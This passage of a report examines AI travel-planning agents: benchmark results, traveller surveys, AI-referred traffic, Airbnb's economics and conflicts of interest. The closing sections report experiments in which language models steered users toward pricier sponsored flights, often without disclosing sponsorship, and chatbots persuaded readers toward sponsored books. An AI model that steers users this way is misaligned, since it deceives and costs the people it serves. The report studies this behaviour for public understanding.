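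Mistakes that cluster within a trip would have a similar effect. An agent that misreads the dates, for example, may book the flights, house and car for the wrong days. If the average accuracy per step stayed the same, more plans would be faultless than the 67% in the simple calculation, but the faulty plans would contain more mistakes on average.

Longer tasks can also make each step harder. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right on 87% of one-step tasks, 81% of two-step tasks and 64% of three-step tasks. If errors at each step were independent, it would have been right on 76% of two-step tasks and 66% of three-step tasks, so it did better than expected on two steps and slightly worse on three.

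If the agent checks its work and fixes four out of five of its errors, accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99.6%, and the chance of a faultless 20-step plan rises from 67% to 92%. Ordinary software can catch errors in prices and dates. Having the model reread its own work is less reliable, because it may misunderstand the request the same way again.

The agent can also ask the user. If a parent checks five of the 20 steps and corrects every mistake in them, the chance of a plan with no mistakes rises from 67% to 74%. Questions are most useful where only the family knows the answer, such as whether the grandmother can manage a single stair at the door. But a parent who has to approve all 20 steps may start pressing "yes" without reading.

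### TravelPlanner and its scores since 2024

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring that lets researchers compare models. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. Agents had six tools for searching about four million records of flights, restaurants, places to stay and other travel information.

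Automatic checks tested each plan against eight common-sense rules and five kinds of user requirement: budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and transport. Under the common-sense rules, for example, every hotel had to exist in the data, no restaurant could appear twice, and the trip had to meet each property's minimum stay. Graduate students made a workable plan for every trip request, and the researchers based each budget on that plan's cost, so there was little money to spare.

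The main score, the final pass rate, counts only plans that pass every check that applies. If ten plans each passed 12 out of 13 checks, they would pass 92% of the checks but have a final pass rate of zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6%, and the other models in the original tests scored zero. Agents entered the wrong details into search tools, repeated actions that had already failed, and invented information. Students took an average of 12 minutes to make a plan, while an agent took one or two.

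Later systems did far better. *ATLAS* (2025) reported 22.7% for a standard method in which a model acts, reviews what went wrong and tries again. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It separates collecting information from planning, then allows up to eight rounds of corrections. Improving the process around the model evidently helps a lot, but a system that does well on TravelPlanner's known rules could still struggle with requests those rules do not cover.

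Requests with many constraints remained difficult. TriFlow passed 80% of the tasks in the hardest group. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a team of agents produced passing plans for 36.8% of requests with at least five constraints, compared with 2.1% for a basic agent. The two papers group the requests differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Budget problems caused 45% of the basic agent's failures. The first and last days typically use 40% to 50% of the money because of flights and accommodation, so an agent that divides the budget equally among the days will misallocate it.

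### Pairing a language model with a constraint solver

Language models are good at understanding requests but can lose track of a budget. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes how researchers combine them with constraint solvers, conventional software that looks for a combination meeting a list of exact conditions, such as a budget. A solver cannot read an ordinary message, so the model turns the request into structured requirements. The model also drafts a trip, which the solver checks and adjusts until it meets the requirements.

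For the family, the model could start with the conditions from its house search, such as the June dates and a bedroom on the entrance floor. It would then add two conditions for the whole trip: the flights, house and car must cost no more than €6,000 in total, and there must be enough time between landing and check-in for the drive.

The solver can rule out many combinations at once. If the cheapest flights and the cheapest suitable house in one week together exceed €6,000, it can skip every other combination for that week. If no trip fits, the solver can prove that none exists in the data, and the agent can then ask the family which condition to relax. A language model working alone might stop after checking a few options, or present a trip that is over budget.

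*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) paired GPT-4 with a solver called Z3 and allowed up to 30 minutes per request. TriFlow later matched or slightly exceeded the best solver-based result on TravelPlanner without using a solver. However, unlike repeated correction by a model, a solver can guarantee that a plan meets the written conditions.

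The solver's guarantee holds only if the model translates the traveller's request correctly. *TripScore* (2025) describes a traveller in Beijing who had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. The model had the solver search for places called "Meeting" and "Rest", and the solver found no possible plan. Leaving out a condition could be worse, because the mistake is harder to notice. Without the condition about the bedroom, the solver may return a house that meets every requirement it was given but has all its bedrooms upstairs.

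### Harder planning tests in 2026

DeepPlanning tests agents on writing a minute-by-minute itinerary with an itemised budget. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, using data from popular Chinese cities. The researchers adjusted the data so that every task had exactly one best solution. Code checked whether each itinerary followed common sense and met all the traveller's requests.

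GPT-5.2 did best in the January tests, yet only 35.0% of its plans were completely correct. It scored 88.5 out of 100 for common sense and met all the traveller's requests in 83.3% of tasks, but one overlooked closing time or overlapping activity was enough to fail an otherwise good plan.

Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, updated in March, shows Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5%, up from 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on common sense and personal requests, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer plans. Average scores can therefore hide differences in how many plans work, which is what matters most to a traveller.

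Smaller models can also do better when a search process explores several possible plans instead of following a single line of reasoning. *HyperMCTS* (2026) used this method to raise Qwen3.6-27B's share of fully correct travel plans from 10.4% to 33.8%.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 800 requests involving flights, hotels, cars and attractions, using invented but consistent data for 375 cities. Of these, 533 had a solution and 267 were impossible because a route was missing, a hotel or other item named in the request didn't exist, or the budget was too small. For the impossible requests, the agent had to refuse and give the right reason.

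| Share of tasks | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No invented flights, hotels, cars or attractions | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Schedule is physically possible and fits opening hours | 86.3% | 44.8% |
| All stated and unstated needs met | 50.7% | 32.8% |
| Completely correct plan, when one exists | 46.2% | 17.1% |
| Correct refusal of an impossible request | 97.0% | 93.6% |

These were the two best agents. The median score for completely correct plans was only 6.6%, so results depend heavily on the choice of model.

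GPT-5.6 most often failed to meet needs that the traveller had not stated. The researchers listed suitable facilities for each type of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, then checked whether the bookings offered them. GPT-5.6 fully met these needs in 46.3% of the tasks where they applied. Its next most common problem, leaving too little time to travel between places, affected 13.3%.

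This part of the test is somewhat unfair to an agent that can talk to its user. The tested agents had to guess what an elderly traveller needed, while a real agent could ask. A real traveller's needs might also differ from the researchers' list. Qi and colleagues limited agents to 15 chargeable tool calls and could not test Claude models from their location, so a score above 46.2% may have been possible even in July.

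Newer models should do better, but a test outside travel suggests that they still make mistakes on jobs with several parts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 76.9%, on *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks for phone assistants.

Some failures in these tests would be minor on a real trip, because a plan fails if it contains any error. Sending a family to a closed café counts as a failure, just as booking a house for the wrong week does. The family can quickly find another café, but they may lose the full cost of the house.

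### Changing a plan during the conversation

Few families give all their requirements in one message. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations in which travellers added requests, contradicted themselves or ran into bad weather and closures. At each turn, the model had to decide whether to produce a plan, ask a question or explain that no plan was possible.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the strongest model overall. When a traveller's needs kept changing, it handled the early updates well, but by the fourth turn its score for preserving earlier requests had fallen to 0.71 out of 1. After the family asks for a cheaper house and a later flight, for example, the agent could suggest a house with stairs despite their earlier request.

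Gemini had a similar problem handling disruptions. It chose the right type of response 90% of the time but scored only 0.60 for meeting the new requests in the revised plan. Its lowest score, 0.41, came in long conversations when an unclear request followed several earlier changes. A system could reduce such mistakes by storing the requirements in a list outside the conversation and checking every new plan against it.

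The same model was much better at the basics. In plans that reached this stage of scoring, it got 0.95 or more for dates, hotels, party size and budget, and 0.81 to 0.84 for restaurants, transport and attractions, which require more detailed choices.

Pace was its worst problem. Chen and colleagues found overly busy days, too little rest or tight connections in 99% of these plans. Other language models, acting as the traveller, also rated nearly all the plans as tiring. Models cannot get tired, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a complaint from someone who took the trip. An agent could easily fix a crowded itinerary by suggesting fewer activities.

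Planning for several people adds another source of failure. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), two of the eight models ended 13% to 27% of their runs stuck repeating the same tool calls, while four almost always finished with a valid plan. Ordinary software can detect and stop such loops, but it is harder to automate decisions such as whether a grandmother's preference should outweigh the children's.

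### Customer-service tests with an airline

An agent that books or changes a trip must also follow a company's rules. The tau-bench tests measure this by having an agent serve a customer played by another language model. The airline version has records for 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026). The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the records.

A typical task in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is to move a customer to an earlier flight. The agent has to find the reservation, check which changes the airline allows, and make the right one. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that tau2-bench, a newer version of tau-bench, scores both the final state of the database and whether the agent told the customer everything necessary. Researchers often run each task several times and count how often the agent succeeds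 every time, because an airline needs the agent to apply the same rule to every customer.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5 on 50 airline tasks, but the test had a serious flaw. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-5, because in some of them the right response is to refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged.

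Researchers have since revised tau-bench, but *J-tau* (2026) reports that it still contains tasks with no solution or no single correct answer. The airline scores above also come from models more than a year old, so they are poor evidence about an agent due in 2027.

The tests are more useful for showing which requests are difficult. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) lists goals that depend on one another, instructions for a fallback if the first choice fails, and actions that change a customer's records. "Move us to Sunday, but only if the house is free, otherwise cancel the car" contains all three. An agent should check whether the house is free before changing the flight or car booking, because it may not be able to undo the change.

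### Evidence from real trips and bookings

Researchers do not appear to have published a systematic test of real trips booked by agents in 2026. Such a test would have agents book the same set of trips on live websites, and would record wrong dates, unexpected charges, failed payments and reservations that the hotel could not find. Triptease (2025) tried a small part of this in April 2025 by asking OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to book a specific hotel through several booking systems. Agents have changed too much since then for the results of that test to be a good guide to current products.

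The available evidence from 2026 mostly concerns recommendations. Greetwell (2026) surveyed 1,000 American leisure travellers in August, of whom 485 had used or tried AI for travel. Of those, 55% said they had received at least one recommendation that was wrong in some way, such as a closed or unavailable attraction. About one in six said AI had recommended a place, tour or activity that did not exist.

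The survey shows that AI tools have suggested invented places to travellers, but it does not give an error rate. Someone who received 200 good suggestions and one bad one counts among the 55%, and the tools covered vary widely in age and quality. Only 11% of the full sample had used AI both to plan a trip and to book something, so travellers have much less experience of booking mistakes.

Press tests tend to be small, so they can reveal faults but not how often those faults occur. For VICE's *Kayak's AI Trip Planner Has a Tourist's Sense of Direction*, a reporter had one conversation with the public test version of Kayak's planner about historic hotels in Quebec City and found its missteps "too great to ignore".

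A seller may refuse an AI agent's booking even if the plan is correct. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 United said it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) specifies that the ban applies to unauthorised third-party agents and also covers check-in and account changes. An agent could therefore find the family's ideal United flight, but a parent might still have to book it.

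### What this means for Airbnb's promises

Current models can probably do most of what Airbnb has promised for finding and comparing homes. The main requirements are dates, party size, budget and location. The best models handle these well, and Airbnb's search engine can check them. The agent would need to ask guests about any requirements they left out. It should also confirm critical details with the host, since even a stronger model cannot correct errors in a listing.

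Suggesting a destination is also feasible if the agent checks that the beaches, restaurants and attractions it recommends exist and are open. Airbnb has good data on homes, but it would need current information from other sources for much of this checking. A bad suggestion does little harm if the family notices it before booking.

Booking a home listed on Airbnb depends less on the model. Airbnb holds the calendar, sets the fees and takes the payment, so its software can confirm the price and dates just before the guest pays. Airbnb can also give its own agent permission to book, which an outside agent may not get. A final screen showing the dates, total price and cancellation terms would let the guest catch many of the remaining mistakes.

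Planning the whole trip is much harder. Airbnb would need live flight information and permission from airlines, and United's ban shows that airlines may refuse. Airbnb's agent would be a third party on an airline's website, just as ChatGPT or Muse is. Agreements with airlines or with a company such as Duffel could provide access, but the agent would still have to make all the parts of the trip fit together.

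Rearranging a trip after something goes wrong may be the hardest promise for Airbnb to keep. Its support assistant already handles some problems with a single booking. If an airline moved the family's flight by a day, the planned agent might have to change the house, the car and the night in Lisbon, while staying within the budget and avoiding stairs. The results from Trip+ suggest that the agent should show the family the complete revised plan before it changes or cancels anything.

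## What travellers want and where they start a booking

Travellers may prefer to plan elsewhere or do the work themselves, even if Airbnb's agent works well. Most American leisure travellers now use AI for some part of a trip, mainly to find ideas and compare options. Far fewer would let it pay without asking them first. Visits from AI assistants have grown quickly but still make up about one in 800 visits to leading travel sites.

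### Using AI for ideas and planning

Phocuswright's *Majority of U.S. Travelers Now Use AI for Trips* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,570 Americans who had taken an overnight leisure trip in the past year and helped to plan it. The travel research firm found that 56% had used AI for at least one trip in those 12 months, whether to plan it, book it or find their way around. PhocusWire gives the earlier figures as 33% in the first half of 2025 and 43% in the second.

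Phocuswright also found that 33% had used general AI platforms such as ChatGPT or Gemini for trip research, almost as many as the 35% who had used search engines. That supports the view that planning will move to general assistants, but only 8% found AI answers sufficient on their own.

In a survey for Expedia Group, YouGov interviewed more than 5,700 adults in the US, the UK and India in March 2026. Only 8% of travellers in the US and UK said they currently relied on AI chatbots and agents when planning a trip, compared with 59% for search engines and 49% for online travel agencies.

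The two results are compatible. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about Lisbon would count towards Phocuswright's 56%, but would probably not say they rely on it. Phocuswright also left out people who had not travelled or had let someone else do the planning. Among all US internet users, 28.7% have used AI for travel guidance, according to EMARKETER's *AI becomes a more trusted travel planning tool*.

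Use of AI is also rising among older people. AARP (2026), an American organisation for people over 50, found that the share of older adults using AI to find travel deals had risen from 8% to 16%.

The best source on AI use at each stage of travel is Amadeus' *Tailored Horizons*, a July 2026 survey of 1,000 American travellers. It found that 53% had used AI for inspiration, 74% for planning, 49% during a trip and 27% for payments.

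These figures are high partly because Amadeus, which sells technology to travel companies, made sure half its sample travelled regularly for business. More than 90% of those business travellers had used AI for a trip, compared with 78% of the whole sample. The share among everyone else was therefore at most 66%, which is closer to Phocuswright's figure.

### Letting AI book and pay

Results vary much more when travellers are asked about booking. *Are Americans Using AI To Plan Their Summer Vacations?* (2026) is a survey by HUMAN Security, a company that helps websites identify and control automated visitors. Mastercard (2026) surveyed travellers on how much they would let AI spend. Phocuswright's *The AI sure hits its stride* (2026), a second article on the February survey, adds figures on booking.

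| What people agreed to | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in booking and paying inside an AI assistant | Amadeus | 65% |
| Would book directly inside an AI platform | Phocuswright | 44% |
| Comfortable with AI booking travel if they approve it before payment | HUMAN Security | 43% |
| Would let an AI assistant handle flight and hotel bookings | Phocuswright | 40% |
| Comfortable booking through an AI platform | Expedia Group | 8% |
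| Would let AI spend up to $1,000 without approval | Mastercard | 33% |
| Would let AI spend within a set budget without further approval | Amadeus | 20% |
| Comfortable with AI booking within their budget and preferences without asking each time | HUMAN Security | 12% |

The gap between Expedia's 8% and Phocuswright's 44% is hard to explain fully. Expedia surveyed two more countries and a broader group of people. Its question apparently did not mention a final approval step, so some people may have imagined giving up control of the purchase. HUMAN Security's question mentioned approval, and 43% of Americans said they were comfortable.

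The sponsors also have a stake in the results, though that doesn't make their figures false. Expedia benefits if hotels and investors believe that people prefer to book with established travel brands. The most cautious results on payment come from HUMAN Security, which sells protection against unwanted bots, and the boldest come from Mastercard, which would like AI agents to make more card payments.

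HUMAN Security's results are nevertheless good evidence that approval matters, because the same people answered both questions. The share who were comfortable fell from 43% with an approval step to 12% without one, and 82% said they would be uncomfortable without it. All three figures for accepting payment without approval are well below half, so Airbnb would lose few customers by making guests press the button to pay.

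People may accept more automation when a trip goes wrong. In the Amadeus survey, 66% of business travellers would let AI rebook a cancelled flight or train automatically, though more than half of them wanted to set limits in advance. But when Amadeus asked all respondents how they preferred to get help during a trip, 62% chose a person, by phone or face to face, and only 7% chose an AI bot. Airbnb has promised help with rebooking, and these answers suggest that guests will want to be able to switch quickly from the agent to a person.

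### How well stated wishes predict behaviour

People often don't do what they say they would, especially with products they have not tried. When Amadeus ran its survey in July, Google had not yet added hotel booking to AI Mode, and ChatGPT's agent could not yet continue on websites that required a user to sign in. Many of the 65% who wanted to book and pay inside an assistant had probably never had a good opportunity, so demand may be higher than the 27% who had used AI for payments. It may also be lower than 65%, because people can express interest without committing to anything.

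Comfort with AI was also a poor predictor of whether people used it for travel. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who were comfortable using AI to plan trips fell from 47% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Yet by February 2026, 72% of Generation Z travellers in Phocuswright's sample had used AI for a trip. The surveys covered different groups, but the contrast is large, and people often use tools they have doubts about.

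### Whether people enjoy planning

Airbnb's argument against quick, automatic booking rests largely on its own figure that 80% of travellers like preparing for trips. Chesky repeated the point in October 2026, according to Chuchvalcová's article *Lidé si plánování dovolené užívají, říká šéf Airbnb* in the Czech magazine Euro. Most of the independent surveys measured trust and usefulness, so they test his claim only indirectly.

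Some of their results support him. When Amadeus asked which parts of travel were frustrating, 58% chose delays and disruptions, but only 34% chose comparing prices and 30% chose finding the best options. Most people evidently do not find the search a great burden. HUMAN Security found that 43% of Americans thought AI would make a trip more generic. In the Amadeus survey, 64% had at least sometimes felt that AI was showing them the same kinds of places.

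Other results suggest that people would like to do less planning. HUMAN Security's respondents most often named saving time (34%) and making planning easier (32%) as benefits, ahead of discovering new destinations (28%). About half thought AI could save them one to three hours on a week's holiday, and another 27% expected to save four to six.

People were also willing to trust AI with some of the more enjoyable work. More of them would trust it to find local activities (64%) than to compare prices (59%). They may still want to do part of that work themselves. The family going to Portugal, for example, might be glad of a list of boat trips and still enjoy choosing one together.

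Jo Lai, an executive at the travel company Hopper's technology business, told Amadeus that most travellers had used conversational tools because they wanted to change a schedule or fix a booking, not "to browse and dream". This is evidence from actual use, but people often contact a travel company because they have a problem, so Hopper would receive many such requests whether or not its customers enjoyed planning.

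Nearly nine in ten of Amadeus' respondents at least sometimes check AI recommendations on other travel websites before they book. They may do this because they like to look around, or because they do not trust the recommendations, in which case they would stop checking as assistants improved. An Airbnb agent designed for browsing would suit people who like to look around but slow down those who check only out of distrust.

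### Visits from AI assistants

Website traffic shows what people do, but only for part of the booking process. Adobe's *How AI is reshaping travel planning* (2026) reports that visits from AI tools to American travel sites rose 119% in the year to July 2026.

The growth started from a very small base. Solis, a search consultant, analysed April 2026 estimates from the data company Semrush for ten leading travel sites in the US. AI tools sent about 0.12% of visits, compared with 21% from unpaid search results. If the AI share kept growing by 119% a year and the search share stayed the same, AI would take more than six years to catch up.

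It may not grow that steadily. Adobe (2026) reported that AI traffic was 2,215% above its October 2024 level in May and 1,822% above it in July. AI traffic was therefore about 17% lower in July than in May, perhaps because many Americans had already planned their summer trips.

Clicks also undercount an assistant's influence. If ChatGPT suggests an Airbnb in the Algarve and the parent opens the Airbnb app that evening, Airbnb records a direct visit. Solis found that 52% of AI visits to the travel sites landed on a homepage or similar entry page, although homepages received only 1.7% of the citations in AI answers. People may compare options inside the assistant and click only when they have chosen a company. Assistants may also link to homepages because those addresses rarely change, and some of the visitors may be software agents.

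By July 2026, visitors from AI tools were booking almost as often as other visitors, according to Adobe. They were 1% less likely to make a purchase, compared with 47% less likely in July 2025.

The improvement was uneven, however, so a headline about July alone makes the change look more settled than it is. According to Adobe's *Q3 AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026), the gap shrank from about 86% in October 2024 to 14% in March 2026, then widened to 28% in May.

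Chance may account for some of the variation. Adobe's travel data covers more than 8 million visits, compared with over a trillion for retail. If AI tools sent 0.12% of the travel visits and 3% of those visitors booked, there would be only about 290 bookings, which could easily vary by 10% by chance. Adobe also has a commercial interest in the subject. Hospitality Today's *Hotels lead travel in AI readability* (2026) reports that Adobe released the research together with a product that helps companies become more visible to AI assistants.

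Chesky's remark that visitors from chatbots book more often than visitors from Google and Adobe's results can both be true. Many visitors from Google are still looking around, whereas Adobe compared AI visitors with everyone else, including loyal customers who had gone straight to a site to book.

Income may also affect how often people who reach a site through AI make a booking. Phocuswright (2026) found that travellers who used AI had a median household income of $129,200, against $104,000 for those who did not. Richer people can afford more trips, and may book more readily however they reach the site.

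### How guests reach Airbnb

Airbnb reported in November 2025 that 90% of its traffic was direct or unpaid. In October 2026, Chuchvalcová reported that more than 90% of visitors came directly. The app helps keep traffic direct, since guests who open it bypass both Google and ChatGPT. Airbnb reported that guests booked 64% of nights through the app in the last quarter of 2025, up from 60% a year earlier.

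A direct visitor may still have started elsewhere, as the parent with ChatGPT did. The traffic figures only show how people arrived at Airbnb, not what led them to consider it or how many people chose another company first.

The danger is greater with new customers, who do not have the app. The number of first-time bookers rose 8% in the last quarter of 2025.

Chuchvalcová also reports that about half of Airbnb's listings appear nowhere else, a figure Chesky did not give in 2025. An assistant without access to Airbnb would miss those homes, but it might find the other half through Vrbo, Booking.com or the owner's website. That share gives Airbnb a substantial advantage over a typical hotel-booking site, though it is much smaller than the phrase "one of a kind" suggests.

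### What the first point of contact is worth

A company whose assistant sends a traveller to a seller can charge a share of the sale, so being the place where travellers start is worth money. Airbnb's 2025 results give a rough idea of how large that share could be.

Airbnb earned revenue of $12.2 billion on gross booking value of $91.3 billion, a take rate of 13.4%, or $134 on a booking for which the guest pays $1,000. Adjusted operating profit (adjusted EBITDA) was $4.3 billion, or about $47 per $1,000, and net income was about $27 per $1,000.

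If an assistant charged Airbnb 3% of the booking, a rate chosen only for illustration, the fee would be $30, or 22% of Airbnb's revenue from the booking. Adjusted EBITDA would fall from $47 to $17, and the booking would make a small net loss before any tax saving.

At 2025 volumes, a 3% fee would cost Airbnb about $274 million, or 6% of adjusted EBITDA, if it applied to a tenth of bookings, and $2.7 billion if it applied to all of them.

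A booking that Airbnb would not otherwise have won also brings in new revenue. If each extra booking adds $47 before the fee, at least 64% of the assistant's bookings must be new for Airbnb to break even (30 / 47 = 0.64). The true threshold is probably lower. Many of Airbnb's costs, such as most of its engineers' pay, do not rise with one more booking, so an extra booking could add more than the average profit. If it added $100, only 30% would have to be new.

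The fee might also replace advertising. If Airbnb already spends $30 on search ads to win a guest, paying an assistant $30 for that guest instead leaves it no worse off. But Airbnb gets most of its visitors without paying for them, so a fee on guests who would have come anyway would be a new cost. Expedia and Booking, which have long bought advertising from Google, have more spending that such a fee could replace.

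Airbnb could try to pass the fee on to hosts. It has been moving many of them to a single service fee of 15.5%, and adding three percentage points would make that 18.5%. Hosts could then raise their prices or list their homes elsewhere. Listing elsewhere would weaken the exclusivity that gives Airbnb some power to refuse the fee.

These calculations need a full year's figures because Airbnb counts bookings and revenue at different times. The hypothetical $30 fee would look like a third of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 but a sixth in the third quarter.

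### Investors' fears and the November share rise

Travel shares fell in September because investors feared that agents such as Muse would take bookings away from travel platforms altogether. Moadel (2026) reported in *Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them* that on 23 September Expedia's shares fell 7%, Airbnb's 6% and Booking's 5%.

Airbnb's shares stood at about $150 the next day. Ehsan (2026), in *Airbnb Slides to $150*, argued that whether investors were right to include Airbnb in the sell-off depended on who owned the supply. Hosts, not Airbnb, own the homes, so the answer depends partly on how many of them keep listing only on Airbnb.

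Six weeks later, on 5 November, Airbnb's shares closed at $170.13, just before the company published its results and confirmed its plan for the agent. They then rose 11% to $188.84 in after-hours trading (Ehsan, 2026, *Airbnb Jumps 11% After Hours on Its Fastest Growth*). The next day they were up by almost 12%.

The rise in Airbnb's share price doesn't necessarily show that investors approved of the planned agent, because Airbnb gave them several other reasons to buy at the same time. Third-quarter revenue was about $120 million more than analysts expected, and Airbnb predicted fourth-quarter revenue above their estimates. It also announced the higher full-year forecast and the new share buyback. *Airbnb-Aktie schießt um +12% hoch* (2026), a German market report, credited the rise to strong bookings, revenue growth and the higher forecast.

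Investors already knew about the agent because Chesky had described it in interviews in September and October. The main new information was the release window, and the agent will bring in no revenue before 2027. The shares had also risen about 13% from their September level before the results came out.

Chief financial officer Ellie Mertz said nights and seats booked would have grown by about 13%, instead of 16%, without Reserve Now, Pay Later, which encourages people to book earlier. The cancellation rate rose from about 16% to 19%. Investors may have reacted partly to bookings that would otherwise have come later or that guests will cancel.

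The share price does not show how much each of these causes contributed, because investors learned of them within a few hours. The market's reaction will be easier to interpret if Airbnb announces a launch date or publishes test results for the agent on a day without other major news.

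## Whose interests a booking platform's agent would serve

Airbnb's planned agent would advise guests on purchases that Airbnb profits from. If the family going to Portugal would be better off in a house listed only on Vrbo, telling them so would lose Airbnb the booking. Nobody outside Airbnb can yet test how the agent will handle this conflict. But researchers have tested other AI agents in similar positions, and many of those agents favoured the company over the customer.

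### Airbnb's stake in the advice

Airbnb would have several interests in each booking. Its agent would recommend a home, its ranking system would determine which hosts the agent considered, and its fee would rise with the price. The agent could also suggest Airbnb's own airport pickup even when a taxi was cheaper. If the stay went badly, Airbnb would decide how much money the guests got back.

The ordinary search page has the same conflict, but guests can scroll past the first home and see the rest. A conversational agent may reduce that page to one sentence of advice, which leaves nowhere to put a "sponsored" label, as Liu points out in *TourMart* (2026). Airbnb's planned screens of maps and photographs would at least have room for labels and alternatives.

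A platform can reply that bad advice loses customers. This argument is stronger for Airbnb than for most travel sites, because Airbnb gets most of its visitors without paying for them and needs them to come back. But it works best for faults that guests can discover. A family that finds four steps at a "step-free" house will remember who recommended it. If guests overpay by €150 for a pleasant house, they will probably never know, because they didn't see the cheaper one.

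General assistants have a similar conflict. Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). An assistant's maker could also earn a fee from the seller that gets the booking. The sources an assistant can use also depend on its maker's licensing deals with publishers, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations. ChatGPT can recommend a house on Vrbo, which Airbnb's agent presumably won't, but OpenAI may have its own reasons to prefer one seller.

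### How steering works

Steering means guiding a user towards options that benefit someone else. Suppose two step-free houses near the same beach are available in the family's week and within the €2,100 budget, but Airbnb earns a larger share from one of them. All the figures are invented.

| | House A | House B |
|---|---|---|
| Total price for the family | €1,900 | €2,050 |
| Airbnb's share | 13% | 16% |
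| Airbnb's revenue from a booking | €247 | €328 |
| Chance that the family books it if it comes first | 10% | 8% |
| Airbnb's expected revenue from putting it first | €24.70 | €26.24 |

A system that ranked homes by how likely the family was to book would put House A first. Ranking by expected revenue would favor House B, although it costs €150 more and suits the family slightly less.

Repeat bookings may not change this. If one family in five books again the next year and brings in another €250, each booking is worth an extra €50 to Airbnb. House B is still ahead, at €30.24 to House A's €29.70. If families who chose House B found out that they had overpaid and only one in ten returned, its value would fall to €28.24, below House A's.

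A uniform fee would do more to protect the family. At the single 15.5% fee to which Airbnb has been moving many hosts, it would expect to earn €29.45 from House A and €25.42 from House B, so the better match would also be the more profitable one. Airbnb would be more tempted to recommend a worse match where its margins differ, perhaps between homes, hotels and its own services, or where sellers pay for prominent placement. Chesky told analysts in February 2026 that Airbnb would eventually look at sponsored listings, once it had worked out AI search.

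The agent could also favour House B without changing the order or showing anything false. It might show House B's terrace in a large photograph and House A as a pin on the map. A comparison table could have rows for the sea view and the pool, where House B does better, but no row for the total price.

The agent could also steer the family through defaults. The checkout page could open with House B selected and an airport pickup already in the basket, so that the family would have to remove the pickup to avoid paying for it. Omissions are harder to notice. The agent might leave out House A, or fail to mention that House B has stricter cancellation terms.

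Airbnb's agent could end up steering guests toward more profitable listings without anyone at the company ordering it, if Airbnb tests many versions and keeps whichever earns most. Liu notes that ordinary sales tests cannot detect this problem, because sales can rise whether the agent finds guests a better match or steers them to a worse one that earns more. Airbnb could check by giving the agent the same requests with and without information about the company's margins, then comparing the recommendations.

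### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants for a flight-booking company. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid it a commission, but did not require them to. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

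In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and in about 65% of those cases they did not disclose the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so checking the agent's facts would not have revealed the problem.

These results suggest that the underlying model might follow such instructions if Airbnb gave them, though they don't show that Airbnb would. Telling the model to serve only the customer may not prevent the problem either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even after the researchers told them to consider only the customer. Newer models may behave differently.

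Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They also tested a simple defence: the user asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models and from 53% to zero among the OpenAI models. Airbnb plans to include comparisons in its interface, so it could protect guests in this way without their having to ask. The table would need to include the total price and the cheaper house.

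People may find it hard to protect themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

| How readers encountered the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
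| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Without them, fewer than one in four people in the persuasion groups noticed any bias. Putting sponsored books first in the chat also had little effect, while persuasive wording had a large one. This suggests that regulators who look only at the order of listings could miss the more powerful form of steering, although a family might think harder about a €2,000 rental than about a free e-book.

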